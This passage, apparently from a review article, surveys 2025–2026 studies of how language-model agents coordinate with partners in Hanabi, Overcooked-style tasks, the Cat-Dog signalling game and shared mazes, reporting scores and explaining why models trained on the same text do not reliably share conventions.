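| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3 → 75.2% | 83.6 → 78.4% | 82.2 → 75.6% | 82.4 → 80.0% |

Success fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and the one increase is small enough to be chance. Running each condition only once is a weakness, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be noise.

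Szlatincsán and colleagues think agents act on wrong predictions. For example, an agent that expects its partner to wash a cup may not wash it. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, as one would expect if the agents were leaving more work to each other. DeepSeek's results also fit this explanation. When the accuracy of its robot's predictions rose from 27.9% to 49.0% under the lenient rule, predicting lowered performance by 2.4 points instead of 7.1. The Llama models did not show this pattern.

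However, the instruction also made the prompt longer and added a list of the partner's possible actions. Each response had a limit of 250 tokens (words or parts of words), so an agent that wrote about its partner had less room to reason about its own action. To test whether wrong predictions lowered success, rather than these other changes, researchers could replace the agents' predictions with correct ones and see whether success recovers.

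An agent that writes a lot about its partner doesn't necessarily understand it. Under the instruction, DeepSeek mentioned the other agent at almost every step, but its robot was the worst of the four at predicting the type of action when it had the least information.

An agent's model of its partner may work better if the agent doesn't have to put it into words. *ToM2Vec* (2026) trains language-model agents to use a learned numerical representation of their partner, which worked better than prompting them to consider the partner's intentions. In Overcooked, agents trained only with a Qwen3-8B partner scored on average 17.3 points higher than the base agent when paired with GPT-5.4. This suggests that what an agent learns about one partner can help with a very different one.

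### Seventeen models play Hanabi

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in Hanabi teams of two to five, usually made up of copies of one model. They gave the models three levels of help:

- The basic version described the visible cards, the discards and what hints had directly revealed.
- A fuller version also listed every colour and rank that each card could still have, gave strategy advice, and told the model to calculate probabilities.
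- In the third version, the model had to make these deductions itself, using its notes from the previous turn.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally scored above 13, while the other language models scored below 10. The best models averaged about 15 to 18, compared with about 24 for specialized agents playing with their training partners. The language models' scores are somewhat inflated because they include points from games in which the team lost all its lives.

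The fuller help improved most results for reasoning models but worsened results for all but one of the other models. When four of the best models had to track the game themselves, they scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower than with the fuller help. A low score in Hanabi can therefore reflect errors in tracking the game as well as misread hints.

The researchers also mixed two models under the third version. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one or more o4-minis scored in between and showed no sign of the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw when they paired separately trained Hanabi agents.

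This is only one pair of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A score in between also doesn't rule out misunderstandings. Suppose a mixed pair would average 13.1, halfway between the two scores, if its players understood each other as well as copies do. If misread hints lowered that average by 1.5 points, it would be 11.6, which is still in between.

The models could also be compatible because, like level 1 off-belief agents, they use few conventions. Language models that take hints fairly literally would be compatible whether or not they had learned any shared conventions from text.

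### Does shared text give models the same conventions?

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly, using several games. In one of them, Cat-Dog, strangers do best if Alice removes the barrier, for a total of 5 points, instead of signalling with the light. The researchers prompted the models to aim to score well with independently developed partners.

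In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and reasoned that "on" would usually mean cat, while GPT-5.2 played Bob and concluded that the natural meaning was dog. Both models were trained on human writing, but this did not lead them to the same code.

The researchers also asked five models to write programs that could play both roles, then paired the programs.

| Who plays Alice and Bob | Average score |
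|---|---|
| The same program | 9.75 |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 |

Programs by different models failed about half the time, as one would expect if they chose their codes independently. Even programs by the same model could clash. Gemini 3 Pro's programs always agreed with one another, but Claude Opus 4.5's averaged −7.50, so the same training text doesn't guarantee the same convention.

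Many of the codes came from the wording of the game. Some programs paired the first animal in alphabetical order with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. The alphabetical order reverses in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The wording of labels can also help agents coordinate. In a small signalling game called Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and signals with action A or C. In one version, either way of matching cards to actions can earn 10, and a safe option earns 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. A method that ignored the labels would have chosen the safe option and earned 8.

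In the original version, only the reverse matching earns 10 every time. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed alphabetical order, so programs written by different models averaged 6.48, compared with 9.48 when one program played both roles. Alphabetical order works much like an incidental cue, since it helps only with partners that happen to use it too.

Renaming Cat-Dog's signals "red light" and "blue light" without changing the payoffs confirmed that wording affects behaviour. With the new names, GPT models removed the barrier more often, while Qwen3-14B did so less often.

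Newer models were not reliably better. At the highest reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the barrier in 74% of trials, Grok 4.5 in 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 11%. The older GPT-5.2 removed it about 75% of the time, but only about 5% when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It usually turned the light on for either pet, so Bob couldn't tell from the light which pet it was.

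Short written advice to avoid arbitrary codes was very effective. With it, all 16 pairings of four models scored exactly 5 in every game. But the advice also discouraged useful conventions. In a similar ten-round game, which gave players time to establish a code, copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points without the advice and 50 with it.

Other studies also suggest that a shared background helps only partly:

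- In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model often coordinated without messages when two players had to make matching choices. They were much less reliable in larger teams.
- *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested signals between isolated models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro or gpt-oss-120b signalled to a different model, 53% to 83% of attempts succeeded. Same-model pairs scored 100%, but only because of how the test cases were selected, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.
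- *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that six mixed teams all did worse on coordination than the same models did with their own copies, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Most of the mixed teams nevertheless earned more on the base tasks, so a good overall score can hide a loss of coordination.

Training on shared text gives models a common language and sometimes an obvious convention. It doesn't determine which convention they use when several seem equally natural, so it is at best a partial explanation for the Hanabi result.

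### When agents can talk

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. In the paired tests, each agent could see about half the squares, and the two had to agree on every move. Most models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. The agents could talk freely, so the results are more about conversation than about reading a silent partner.

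Talking didn't prevent agents from using conflicting conventions. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as row then column, but the second read them as column then row. The mistake wasn't immediately obvious because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order.

In mixed pairs, results depended on which model spoke first. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 spoke first, it typically defined the coordinates and asked for the missing squares, but it partly copied its weaker partner's looser style when that partner started.

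Mixed pairs generally scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself, but they sometimes scored lower than the weaker model did with its own copy. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. This is better evidence of incompatibility than a score between those of the two same-model pairs would be, because the weaker model's lack of skill can't explain it.

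The researchers also had o3 write only the opening message before a weaker model took over. This greatly improved the results of two weaker models. The longer the weaker agents had already been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3.
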